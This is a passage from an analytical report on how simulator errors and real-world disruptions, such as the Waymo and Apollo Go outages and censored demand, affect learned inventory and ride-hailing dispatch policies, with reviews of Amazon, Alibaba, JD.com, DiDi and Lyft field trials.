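*Bridging Policy and Real-World Dynamics* (2026) simulated shared micromobility vehicles, rather than ride-hailing cars, in Chicago on Labor Day 2022, when the city also had a music festival, an African arts festival and a Polish food festival. A large language model received a description of the regions where demand would surge and changed the rebalancing plan accordingly, which raised the reported performance to 92.87%. The researchers assumed that the operator knew these regions before anyone requested a vehicle, which is reasonable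 for a festival with a published address but not for a sudden road closure.

Neither of the two 2021 experiments included a storm, a closed road or the collapse in travel during the pandemic. In both, the fleet also kept working throughout the test days.

### When the cars disappear

Rebalancing can become harmful when many cars drop out. Suppose demand in the two-zone example is 70/30, as in training, and 40 of the 70 cars in A stop working. Thirty cars remain in each zone, and all of them find riders. A policy that still aims for a 70/30 split would move 12 cars from B to A, and those 12 would carry no riders during the move. Similarly, in the Chicago simulations with fewer than 75 cars for 1,500 trips, waits were longer under both the learned policy and the perfect-forecast rule than with no rebalancing.

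In San Francisco, a driverless fleet disappeared within hours. A power cut on December 20, 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence of events:

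1. At about noon, cars began to meet dark signals and at first had no notable trouble.
2. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
3. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation far exceeded their usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.
4. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and told the remaining cars to park or return to a depot.

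Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to continue without help. Some were ordinary traffic delays, and the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all 1,593 stops. The cars also successfully crossed over 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

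The Waymo cars stopped because too many of them needed help from the same remote workers at once, not because of learned dispatch. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in help requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often.

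Fleet control could still have helped with the recovery. A Stanford CIS commentary points out that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so the operator may have had to free particular cars first. That order is difficult to plan if the controller treats each car as independent.

A longer disruption followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). The Wuhan fleet had over 1,000 cars in late 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026), so perhaps a tenth of it stalled. Apollo Go suspended the whole service the next day.

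*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a rule that makes cars stop where they are. Baidu had not published the cause by early September. None of these accounts attributes the stoppage to learned dispatch, so the case, like San Francisco's, is evidence of how suddenly supply can vanish, but it doesn't show how well a learned policy performs when that happens.

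Both events expose a weakness in a common way of simulating breakdowns, which treats each car's failure as independent. Real cars share a power grid, a cloud connection and a team of remote workers, so they can fail together. A simulator that takes each of 1,000 cars out of service independently, with a probability of 5%, will usually have about 50 cars out and very rarely more than 70. It will practically never have 100 out at once, let alone lose the whole fleet by the next day.

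Conditions shifted again when the Wuhan service resumed after about four months. Riders could request cars in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that users completed rides in one district, while users in another could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. A policy trained on the old citywide service would have faced a smaller service area, a changed fleet and different riders all at once.

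Disruptions can also compound each other. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that during gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Slow traffic reduced the number of usable cars, and the stranded cars slowed traffic further. The Chicago simulator could not have reproduced this because its cars never needed to refuel and did not affect congestion.

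In November 2026, Waymo's Bay Area service changed three times within a week. State regulators barred its cars from California freeways on November 17, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Such a ban lengthens some of the trips a dispatch policy assigns, though the freeways stay open to other traffic. On November 18, Waymo suspended the service because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that Waymo announced another pause from November 23 because of a forecast.

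A pause at one company probably also shifts demand at its competitors. Waymo serves tens of thousands of trips a day in California, and when it stops, some of those riders will request a car from Uber or Lyft. Either company's policy would then face a jump in requests, concentrated in the areas where Waymo normally operates, even though the company's own fleet was working as usual.

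## Errors in inventory simulators built from past records

Large retailers build their inventory simulators from their own records, which depend on what they ordered in the past. The records contain no sales of out-of-stock goods and no deliveries for orders that were never placed. A new policy is useful only if it orders differently from the old one, so simulating it often requires the missing data.

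### Replaying past demand

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon turned its records into a simulator. The paper treats a product's demand, lead times, selling price and purchase cost as exogenous. It includes selling price mainly because a large retailer matches its competitors' prices. The simulator takes these quantities from past records and recalculates stock from the new policy's orders.

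Suppose customers wanted 90, 130 and 100 units of a product in three successive weeks. The shop started with 100 units, orders arrived after one week, and the old policy ordered 100 units every week. The shop had 10 units left after the first week, lost 20 sales in the second and sold its last unit in the third. With a penalty b of 9 per lost sale and a holding cost h of 1 per leftover unit, the total cost was 190. The simulator scores a policy that orders 120 units a week by repeating the arithmetic with the same demand. Under that policy, the shop would have lost no sales and ended the three weeks with 10, 0 and 20 units, at a cost of 30.

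Replaying recorded demand makes the problem much easier than general reinforcement learning, where a learner must try an action to find out what it leads to. Madeka and colleagues note that with two possible actions per period, the number of trials a general problem requires can double with every extra period. Replay avoids this growth because one record of demand is enough to calculate the result of every sequence of orders.

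### Sales that never happened

Maggiar and colleagues count only uncensored demand, the amount customers wanted to buy, as exogenous. Sales also depend on the stock, and therefore on the old policy. In the example, the shop had only 110 units to sell in the second week, so it recorded sales of 90, 110 and 100 units over the three weeks. The table shows how the two costs change if the simulator replays those sales as though they were demand.

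| Policy | Cost when replaying demand | Cost when replaying sales |
|---|---|---|
| Order 100 a week (old) | 190 | 10 |
| Order 120 a week (new) | 30 | 70 |

The new policy is better, but in the simulator it looks seven times as expensive as the old one, because the records omit the old policy's lost sales and include no customers for the extra units the new policy orders.

More records of the same kind don't help. If the newsvendor from the earlier examples always stocks 100 papers, the average demand, they sell out on half of all days. The 90th percentile of sales is then 100, so a policy fitted to the sales will order 100 again. That order costs about 80 a day, compared with 35 for the right one.

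Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand*, study how much can be learned from such records. If a week began with y units, the records show the exact demand only if it was below y. Otherwise, they show only that demand was at least y. They cite an earlier impossibility result showing that, for every learning method, there are some problems in which censoring causes an error that more data cannot remove. However, their own condition requires the records to cover only the levels of demand that matter to the best policy, rather than every level.

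In a one-period version of their formula, one adds up 1/n over every unit of stock that the best policy holds, where n is the number of past weeks in which the shop held that unit too. A smaller sum gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the best stock is 126 units and the shop has 100 weeks of records:

- If it held at least 126 units every week, the sum is 126/100, or 1.26.
- If it held 100 units in 90 of the weeks and 126 in the other ten, the sum is 100/100 + 26/10, or 3.6. The guarantee is as strong as it would be with 35 weeks of complete records.
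- If it never held more than 100 units, it has learned nothing about the last 26, and further weeks at the same stock level will not change that.

Han and colleagues' method for a fixed set of records deliberately favours lower stock, where the records are more informative. Their method for a shop that is still trading instead starts with high stock and lowers it as demand becomes clearer, which gives the shop better records but higher holding costs.

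### Amazon's correction from page views

An online retailer can measure interest in a product it has run out of, because customers still open the product's page. Madeka and colleagues use these views to fill in the missing demand:

corrected demand = sales while in stock + C × page views while out of stock

Here C is the product's usual number of purchases per view. Suppose customers viewed the product's page 1,000 times in a week, and the product was in stock for only the first 600 views. Those views produced 60 sales, so C is 0.1. At that rate, the other 400 views add 40 units, and the corrected demand is 100 units.

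The formula assumes that people who found the product unavailable would have bought it at the usual rate. It overestimates lost sales when a customer checks the page every day until the product returns, because it counts each view separately. It underestimates them during panic buying, so the correction is least reliable in the kind of week that is most important for training a policy. If the true rate doubled to 0.2 during the last 400 views, for example, the shop lost 80 sales but the correction adds only 40.

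Physical shops have no page views. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a public dataset on fresh-food retail, instead marks the hours in which each product was out of stock. The proposed correction keeps the recorded sales for the in-stock hours and estimates demand in the out-of-stock hours from those sales, discounts, the weather and the calendar. At Alibaba, Xie and colleagues extrapolate from the time of day a product sold out. If a product sold out halfway through the day after 30 sales, the simplest such estimate is 60 for the whole day, which is too low if most customers come in the evening.

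### When the location of stock changes demand

Recovering all lost sales still doesn't make demand fully exogenous. Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management*, point out that local stock affects the delivery date Amazon shows a customer, which affects whether the customer buys.

In one example, the old policy kept ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. Four customers in Los Angeles ordered, and the goods crossed the country at high cost. A new policy would keep five units in each city and serve all four customers locally. Both policies leave six units in total, so a simulator that tracks only the national total cannot distinguish them. The old records also contain no local deliveries, so the simulator cannot learn their cost from those records.

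Savorgnan and colleagues extend the page-view correction to delivery speed. Suppose 5% of viewers buy when the page offers delivery in four days, and 8% when it offers delivery tomorrow. The method assumes that each viewer has drawn a random number between 0 and 1 and buys if it is below the purchase rate. Viewers who bought with slow delivery drew less than 0.05, so they would also buy with fast delivery. Those who did not buy drew between 0.05 and 1, so 3/95 of them, or about 3.2%, would buy with fast delivery. For a record of 1,000 views and 50 purchases with slow delivery, the method estimates 50 + 30 = 80 purchases with fast delivery.

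This keeps the simulated customers close to the real ones, but it requires good estimates of both rates, including for delivery dates the old policy seldom offered. The early results for the network that predicts which warehouse each unit leaves from cover only stock positions like those in the records.

### Missing lead times and short deliveries

A retailer learns a supplier's lead time only in weeks when it places an order. Madeka and colleagues therefore drew lead times from a forecast instead of replaying them. But the gaps in the records may not be random. If buyers know that a factory closes every February and place no orders then, the records lack lead times for the weeks when they would be longest. Goods that a new policy orders in February could then arrive on time in the simulator but a month late in reality.

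Madeka and colleagues' simulator also assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order. They warned that this could reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy that buys more than another may do worse in the simulator but better in practice, where the extra stock covers weeks with short deliveries. They recommended constantly checking the simulator against reality.

Short deliveries are hard to replay because a supplier's limit stays hidden until an order exceeds it. If an order of 100 units arrived in full, the record doesn't show how many units would have arrived from an order of 200. As Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, the shop can also receive more than the policy requested, because purchasing software rounds orders up to full cases or to the supplier's minimum.

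### A bound on the error

Madeka and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gaps can distort a backtest. Let J be the true expected reward per product over T weeks, and J̃ the average that the simulator calculates after the retailer has filled in the missing data. Their Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|J − J̃| ≤ T (R_max − R_min) × [ ε + √( ln(2|Θ|/δ) / (2N) ) ]

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards, N is the number of products, and |Θ| is the number of policies being compared. The imputation error ε is the average distance between the true distribution of the missing data and the distribution the retailer used to fill them in. The square root is a sampling term that shrinks as the number of products grows.

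Suppose T is 52 weeks and a product's weekly reward lies between −20 and 80, so the largest possible error is 5,200. With a million policies, δ at 5% and the 80,000 products in Amazon's dataset, the sampling term is about 0.01. If ε is 0.05, the bound is about 314, of which 260 comes from the imputation error. Adding products can remove only the other 54, which comes from sampling.

An ε of 0.05 is also harder to achieve than it looks, because it applies to a product's whole history. An error of 1% in each of 52 missing weeks can build up to about 41% over the year, which raises the bound to about 2,170.

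The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a real neural network. A network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2 to the power of 3.2 million forms. With 80,000 products, the sampling term is then 3.7, so the bound exceeds the largest possible error. The theorem does explain why replay can work with realistic amounts of data and why the quality of the filled-in data matters so much.

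It also depends on two assumptions that matter for distribution shift. The first is that products are independent. If a common influence gives the results of any two products a correlation of just 0.01, the average over 80,000 products is only about as precise as an average over 100 independent ones. Using 100 instead of 80,000 in the formula raises the sampling term from 0.01 to 0.30.

The theorem also assumes that the process that generated the records stays the same, since J is the expected reward under that process. An economy-wide shock violates both assumptions, because it moves the demand for thousands of products in the same week and makes the next year unlike the last. A retailer with 2018 records of 80,000 products has 80,000 demand histories, but they all come from the same economy.

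### Amazon's learned model of deliveries

In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Andaz and colleagues tried to correct how the simulator models deliveries. In the older version, each order arrived in full after a single lead time. They replaced this with a neural network that generates deliveries one at a time, predicting the size and date of each from the order and the deliveries so far. They trained it on purchase orders placed between May 2017 and February 2019 for 250,000 products, and tested it on 100,000 ordering decisions from the following year.

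The network predicted timing well. Of the orders with a predicted 20% to 30% chance of being complete by a given date, 24% were complete by then. It predicted quantity less accurately. Each additional unit it predicted corresponded to 1.06 to 1.15 actual units, depending on the number of weeks since the order.

The simulator could mislead a policy during training because it converts predicted deliveries into fractions of the order, then treats those fractions as fixed when calculating how a slightly larger order would change the reward. This is accurate for a supplier with a low yield but not for one that has reached its capacity. If the supplier can send only 60 units and the policy orders 100, the simulator calculates that ordering one more unit would add 0.6 of a unit to the delivery, when it would add nothing.

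In the backtest from February 2019 to February 2020, a DRL policy trained with single deliveries earned 9.6% more than a base-stock baseline, and one trained with the learned deliveries earned 17.8% more. The second policy placed larger orders for products whose suppliers tended to deliver less.

The second policy had an advantage because the backtest ran in the simulator it was trained in, which is why Andaz and colleagues call the result unsurprising. They use the eight-point gap to illustrate how much a wrong simulator can hurt a policy's performance, with the learned simulator standing in for reality. The illustration is fair, but it doesn't establish that the learned simulator resembles reality. The data also stop on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted supply chains worldwide, so the backtest isn't a severe test of the delivery model.

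### Three field trials at Amazon

Amazon then compared both kinds of policy with its existing production system, which was a base-stock policy. The trials lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The table gives changes relative to the existing system, and a dash marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| | Trial 1: single deliveries | Trial 2: learned deliveries | Trial 3: learned deliveries |
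|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | – | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | – |
| Sales | – | +3.4% | +1.8% |

Trial 1 is also the field trial in Madeka and colleagues' paper, which reports that inventory fell by about 12%, plus or minus 6 points, for 10,000 products over 26 weeks. The two estimates are compatible. In that paper's backtest, the same kind of policy earned about 21% more than a newsvendor rule. In the field it produced no measurable gain in revenue, although holding less stock for the same revenue is still valuable.

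The 31.1% rise in units ordered is odd because stock fell and sales hardly changed. One possible explanation is that suppliers often delivered less than the policy ordered, and the policy then reordered the shortfall. Its simulator did not include short deliveries.

The gains in Trials 2 and 3 were real but far smaller than the 17.8% in the backtest. The production system may have performed better than the backtest's baseline, and the simulator may have overstated the performance of the policy trained in it. The trials cannot separate these explanations. They also do not measure the value of the learned deliveries, because none of them ran the two DRL policies side by side.

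Andaz and colleagues also used the trials to check the simulators. They replayed Trial 1 in both simulators, and the real change in inventory fell within the margin of error of the one with learned deliveries. In Trial 3, they compared the network's errors on products under the new policy with those on products under the old one. Nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, but the margins of error were wide, at about ten percentage points for goods received in the first week after an order.

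The network's predictions of how much would arrive had worsened since the 2019–20 test by a similar amount in both groups. This suggests that the cause was a change in suppliers' deliveries over time, not the new policy. Without the control group, Amazon could easily have blamed the policy.

### A newer test of replay

In October 2026, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon published a more detailed comparison, *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*. They used a year-long randomised deployment of a reinforcement-learning policy on about 20,000 products. Each week they started the simulator from the real stock, replayed the actual demand, prices and lead times, and compared the result with the records for each product. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that real and simulated quantities agree in scale, and an R² of 1 would mean that they agree for every product in every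 week.

| Quantity | Real units per simulated unit | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Units received | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Inventory | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sales | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The close match for sales is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because it replays real demand and simulated sales are therefore almost bound to be right whenever the product is in stock. The poor match for orders is more informative. The company bought only about 0.7 units for each unit bought in the simulation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simulator left out other systems that changed the policy's orders before they reached suppliers, but they could not confirm this. When they let the simulator run without resetting it to the real stock each week, the R² for units received fell from 0.47 to 0.12.

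The deployment also allowed a direct test of whether demand and lead times are exogenous. Products received the new policy at random, so if demand and lead times were exogenous, they should have been the same in both groups. Prices and purchase costs were the same, but demand and lead times differed by statistically significant amounts. Wang and colleagues describe these differences as small because the policy explained only 1% to 2% of the variation.

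A low share of variation is a weak reason to dismiss the differences, since it can simply reflect how much products differ from one another. If the paper measures lead time in weeks, as its equations do, the difference in lead time was about 0.36 weeks, or about a seventh of the 2.5-week median in Madeka and colleagues' data. The difference in demand could arise because better-stocked products offer faster delivery, as Savorgnan and colleagues would predict, or because the correction for lost sales is incomplete.

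Even so, the flawed simulator was more useful than old records for forecasting the total volume of goods arriving at warehouses. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting network on simulated runs of the new policy and another on real data from earlier policies. The network trained on simulations had the lower average error in both deployments they studied. In the second, which covered about 100,000 products for three months, its error three weeks ahead was 9.4%, compared with 28.1% for the network trained on real data. A total can be accurate while the figures for single products are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Accurate totals are therefore less useful for an ordering policy, which sets orders product by product.

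### Alibaba's case for a simpler simulator

Alibaba took the opposite approach to Andaz and colleagues by training DeepStock, its policy for Tmall, with fixed lead times. The training also used full deliveries and inferred demand. Xie and colleagues argue that easier training outweighs realism. They also point out that a trained policy still works when a shipment is late, because it takes the actual stock level as input and orders accordingly, though it may not order well.

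Alibaba cannot measure the cost of lost sales directly because it never observes them. Instead, it tracks the stockout rate, which is the share of days on which a product sells out, and the turnover time, which is the average number of days a unit spends in stock. It has published three comparisons based on these figures.

In July 2024, DeepStock began managing 10% of the products that Alibaba imports. Compared with the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time by 9.53 days. But Alibaba had picked these products because their inventory was performing poorly. Suppose a product's stock usually lasts 40 days but varies between 30 and 50. A team looking for problems will choose it when it is at 50, and it will probably move back towards 40 under any policy. Subtracting the change in the other products does not remove this effect, because nobody chose those at their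 worst. The pilot is therefore good evidence that DeepStock did not harm these products, but only weak evidence of how much it helped.

In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left too few products for a control group, so the company simulated what its previous system would have done that month, using the actual, irregular lead times and ordering dates. Compared with the simulation, turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear difference in stockouts. Assuming stock worth 5 billion yuan on average, Alibaba estimates that the policy reduces stock by 350 million yuan and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

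This compares a real result with a simulated one, so any bias in the simulator also biases the estimate. Wang and colleagues' figures suggest how large such a bias can be. Real inventory was 0.90 times the amount in their simulator with weekly resets and 1.04 times the amount without them. For a product with 30 simulated days of stock, the simulator would be three days too high with resets and about one day too low without them. Alibaba's simulator may be more accurate, but an effect of one or two days is within that range of error. Simulating DeepStock for the same month and comparing the result with its real stock would help to measure the bias.

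In July and August 2025, when Alibaba also retrained the policy, turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than a year earlier. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that much else could have changed in a year. They chose those months because neither has a major sales event. This makes the two years easier to compare but leaves out the weeks when inferred demand is most likely to be wrong.

JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, tested a policy that also learned from replayed demand, with supplier lead times as an input (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *ORPR*). In September 2025 the policy managed part of the stock of three kinds of snack, while the company's usual algorithm managed the rest as a control group. Turnover time fell by 5.27 days, holding costs fell by about 30% and products were in stock 2.29% more often. The control group makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with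 a simulated alternative, but the trial covered only 331 products for one month.

None of these results shows that a simple simulator trains better policies than a realistic one. To test this, a company would have to train one policy in each simulator and randomly assign products to the two policies over the same period. Alibaba's argument rests on its experience, and Amazon's evidence for realistic deliveries comes mainly from a backtest that favoured them.

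Both companies could be right about their own suppliers. Lead times in Alibaba's data are typically five or seven days, while Amazon's median was two and a half weeks. If the standard deviation of lead times at both companies is 20% of their length, it is 1.4 days for a seven-day lead time and 3.5 days for Amazon's median. Treating lead times as fixed would then leave two and a half times as many days of demand uncovered at Amazon as at Alibaba.

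## Errors in ride-hailing simulators

Unlike an inventory simulator, a fleet simulator has to move every car through traffic and predict which offers drivers accept and how long riders wait. Most leave out part of this, which usually makes the fleet look more capable than it is.

### From zones to single cars

The simplest simulators, like the one Gammelli and colleagues used, are macroscopic. They track how many cars are in each zone and move cars between zones, with a given travel time for each pair of zones. A car has no position within its zone, and extra cars never slow traffic.

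Mesoscopic simulators follow cars along roads but simplify how they drive. In the version Tresca and colleagues use, each road consists of queues. On a clear road, a car crosses a queue of length L in time L/v, where v is the maximum speed. Once the number of cars passes a threshold, each car must also keep a minimum time gap behind the one in front. The gap depends on the congestion in this queue and the next, so the fleet's own cars can slow each other down.

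Microscopic simulators model each vehicle separately. *Leveraging Eclipse MOSAIC for Modeling and Analyzing Ride-Hailing Services* (2024) compared simulated rides with real logbooks. Most simulated rides took about as long as the real ones, but the simulated cars were slightly faster. The data omitted drivers' breaks and refuelling.

A simulator can use a real street map and still have unrealistic traffic. In *RideGym*, Zhao, Hu and Li (2026) compare 11 fleet simulators, ten of which use real road networks. Their own simulator sends each car along the shortest route at a fixed average speed. It omits congestion and accidents, as they say most existing work does. Some simulators instead add more of the operator's decisions. *HRSim* (2025), for example, simulates pricing, routing, matching and repositioning together.

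### How each omission biases a policy

The table gives the most likely direction of each bias, other things being equal.

| Omission | What happens in the simulator | Bias in the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion from the fleet | Extra cars never slow traffic | Too many empty trips, especially into busy areas |
| Pickup times | Any idle car in a zone can serve a rider at once | Too few spare cars in each zone |
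| Cancellations | Every match becomes a paid trip | Too many matches with long pickups |
| Refusals | Drivers go wherever the policy sends them | Too few cars in areas that drivers avoid |
| Drivers who relocate by themselves | Idle cars stay where they are | Too many cars sent to busy areas |
| Charging | Cars never need to stop | Too little battery left for busy hours |
| Rival platforms | Riders and drivers have nowhere else to go | Waits that are too long for both |

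A simulator that leaves out pickup times can greatly overstate how many riders a fleet can serve. Suppose a fleet has 100 cars and the average ride takes 15 minutes. Without pickups, it can serve 400 riders an hour. With five-minute pickups, it can serve 300. If demand exceeds that, the nearest free car is farther away, and once pickups take 15 minutes the fleet serves only 200. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* describes this downward spiral, known as a "wild goose chase", as a risk for ride-hailing platforms. Training without pickup times doesn't reward a policy for avoiding it.

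A simulator that omits cancellations can rank two matches in the wrong order. A $30 trip that is cancelled half the time is worth $15 on average, less than a $20 trip that is nearly always completed. A cancellation also wastes the time the driver spent heading to the pickup.

Two omissions can also cancel out. Suppose a district needs 20 more cars and the policy directs 20 there. If ten other drivers go there on their own, the district has ten cars too many. If half of the 20 also refuse, the right number arrives by luck. Tresca and colleagues avoid both problems by modelling driverless cars, and note that their method suits ordinary fleets only if drivers comply.

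Driverless electric cars still need to charge. If each car charges for four hours a day, a fleet of 120 has 100 cars available on average, and fewer when many are charging at once. *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) therefore treats dispatch and the use of chargers as one problem.

An omission biases a policy only if it affects some decisions more than others. If every trip takes 10% longer than in the simulator, the simulated profit is too high, but the best car for each rider may stay the same.

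### Why replay is weaker for trips than for stock

In inventory control, one record of demand is enough to evaluate any sequence of orders, but in ride-hailing each trip moves a car and changes which riders it can serve next.

Suppose one free car in zone A has two possible riders. One will pay $10 to go to zone B, and the other will pay $15 to go to zone C. The old policy took the first rider, and the car then found a $20 trip in B. Someone in C wanted a $25 trip, but the app showed no cars nearby, so they closed it without making a request. A simulator that replays the recorded requests values the old choice at $30 and the alternative at $15, although the alternative would have earned $40. The records capture demand more fully in places where the old policy sent cars.

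Records can also overstate demand. A rider who fails to get a car may try three times, which leaves three requests for one trip.

Most possible matches have no recorded outcome. With ten riders and ten drivers there are up to 100 pairs, but the platform can match at most ten. In *GenMatch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a matching system they built for the ride-hailing company DiDi. They had no outcomes for offers DiDi never sent, so they left those pairs out when they trained the part of the network that predicts cancellations and acceptances. A simulator cannot leave them out, because a new policy may choose them, so it needs a model that predicts whether the driver would have accepted.

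A simulator that uses a model to predict whether drivers will accept offers can overstate the performance of a policy that uses the same predictions. Suppose drivers would accept 70% of offers, whichever driver-rider pairs the platform chose, but the model's predictions range from 60% to 80%. A policy that picks the pairs with the highest predictions will have 80% of its offers accepted in the simulator and 70% in reality.

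Drivers and riders also react to the policy, which makes ride-hailing the main case of policy-induced shift. Suppose drivers accept 80% of long pickups when they are offered one per work shift. A new policy trained on records of this behaviour offers them five, and drivers start to refuse half of them. The records were accurate, but the new policy changed the behaviour they described. Retraining on the new records may lead the policy to avoid long pickups, after which drivers become willing to accept them again.

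Tresca and colleagues assume that neither demand nor prices depend on how the operator controls the fleet. They suggest relaxing this assumption by training in a simulator that models demand and surge pricing. That would help only if the simulator correctly modelled how demand and prices react to the operator's decisions, and records from before the new policy contain little evidence about those reactions.

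### From a coarse simulator to a finer one

Tresca and colleagues tested how much performance a policy loses when it is trained in a coarse traffic model. They trained one policy in a macroscopic model of Luxembourg, which took 17 hours, and another in a mesoscopic simulator, which took five days. They then ran both policies in the mesoscopic simulator, which includes traffic lights and other road users and reproduces real traffic data. The test covered ten regions from 4 to 6 p.m. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

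| Policy | Profit | Revenue | Cost of empty trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 34.7 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Cars spread evenly | 36.0 | 38.3 | 1.90 |
| Trained in the coarse simulator | 36.4 | 38.5 | 1.67 |
| Trained in the fine simulator | 36.7 | 38.5 | 1.35 |
| Optimiser that knows future demand | 37.6 | 38.2 | 0.56 |

Coarse training lowered profit by 0.8% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 1.1%. The loss is about 15% of the $2,000 that rebalancing added under the other policy. The two policies earned the same revenue, but the coarsely trained policy spent 24% more on empty trips. This bias is expected from a simulator in which empty cars cause no congestion, though one comparison in one city is not enough to prove the cause.

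The finer simulator still had fixed demand and cars that always followed instructions, so the test doesn't show how people react. Its result may also not hold in other cities. *Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) tested 18 ways of reducing simulator error in traffic-signal control on ten road networks. Except for methods that addressed errors in carrying out actions, a method that helped in one case could fail in another.

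In Tresca and colleagues' other tests, changes in demand hurt performance far more than the coarse traffic model did. A policy trained on Luxembourg's afternoon peak earned 2.3% less than the optimiser in the afternoon, but up to 18% less at night. Adding night and morning traffic to its training cut the night-time gap to 5.8%.

Performance fell even further when demand suddenly shifted in New York. In ordinary conditions, a policy trained only in Brooklyn earned $56,400, close to the optimiser's $57,200. When demand shifted in Forest Hills, Queens, the policy earned $24,700, while the optimiser earned $57,500. A policy trained to adapt across several cities earned $49,800 under the same shift.

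### The DiDi field test

Companies compare matching policies by switching a whole city back and forth between them, a design known as a switchback. Splitting the riders between two policies would bias the comparison, because both groups compete for the same drivers. If the new policy leaves cars in better places, riders under the old policy benefit too.

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, tested a matching algorithm this way in five of DiDi's international cities. It keeps a table of how much a free car is worth in each location and updates it every ten seconds from live matches. Every two seconds it matches drivers with riders, scoring each possible pair as

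probability of completion × (weighted fare + weighted gain in location value − weighted penalty)

The penalty can represent costs such as a long pickup. For two weeks, this algorithm alternated every three hours with DiDi's standard one, which did not consider later trips. The table gives the changes relative to the standard algorithm, together with earlier results from DiDi's simulator for the two cities that had both tests.

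| City | Calls (millions) | Driver income, simulated | Driver income, field | Completion rate, simulated | Completion rate, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +4.28% | +1.98% | +3.57% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.36% | +1.26% | +1.64% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | – | +0.28% | – | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | – | −0.74% | – | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.19 | – | +0.15% | – | −1.10% |

Driver income rose by 1.34% when cities are weighted by calls and by 0.58% when they are weighted equally. Cities I and II account for 86% of the calls. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that looking ahead helps less in small cities because drivers and riders are sparse there. They give no margins of error for the field results, so the small losses may be noise.

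They also call the simulator fairly realistic because the simulated and real changes went in the same direction. Agreement in direction is a weak test of realism. In City I, the simulated gain in completion rate was about 14 times the real one. The simulator also ranked City I above City II on this measure, but the field test showed the opposite order. The simulations included neither of the cities where the completion rate fell.

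Simulator error is only one possible reason for the gap. The field version lacked a component that discards matches likely to fall through, and DiDi's business rules suited the old algorithm. The simulated baseline, which minimised pickup distances, may also have been weaker than the one in the field.

DiDi then adopted the algorithm fully in one city in late December 2021. A comparison with 36 other cities gave an estimated improvement of about 5.3%, on an undisclosed mix of measures. This is weaker evidence than the switchback because it covers one city for a short time, starting in a holiday period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the reliably measured gains at about one percent.

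### The Lyft field test

In 2021, Lyft ran its switchback experiment for a month in every city it served. The new algorithm estimates how much a free driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours, and updates the estimate from live requests and matches. Lyft randomly assigned time slots in each region to the old or new algorithm, then reversed the assignment a week later, so a Monday-morning slot under one algorithm had a matching Monday-morning slot under the other.

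The share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by a relative 13%, so a share of 5% would have dropped to 4.35%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, but the estimate depends on its internal models.

Neither DiDi's algorithm nor Lyft's used a neural network to estimate these values. Lyft considered one but found it too opaque for such a critical system. The two tests are therefore good evidence for reinforcement learning in ride-hailing, but only indirect evidence for DRL.

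### What switching can miss

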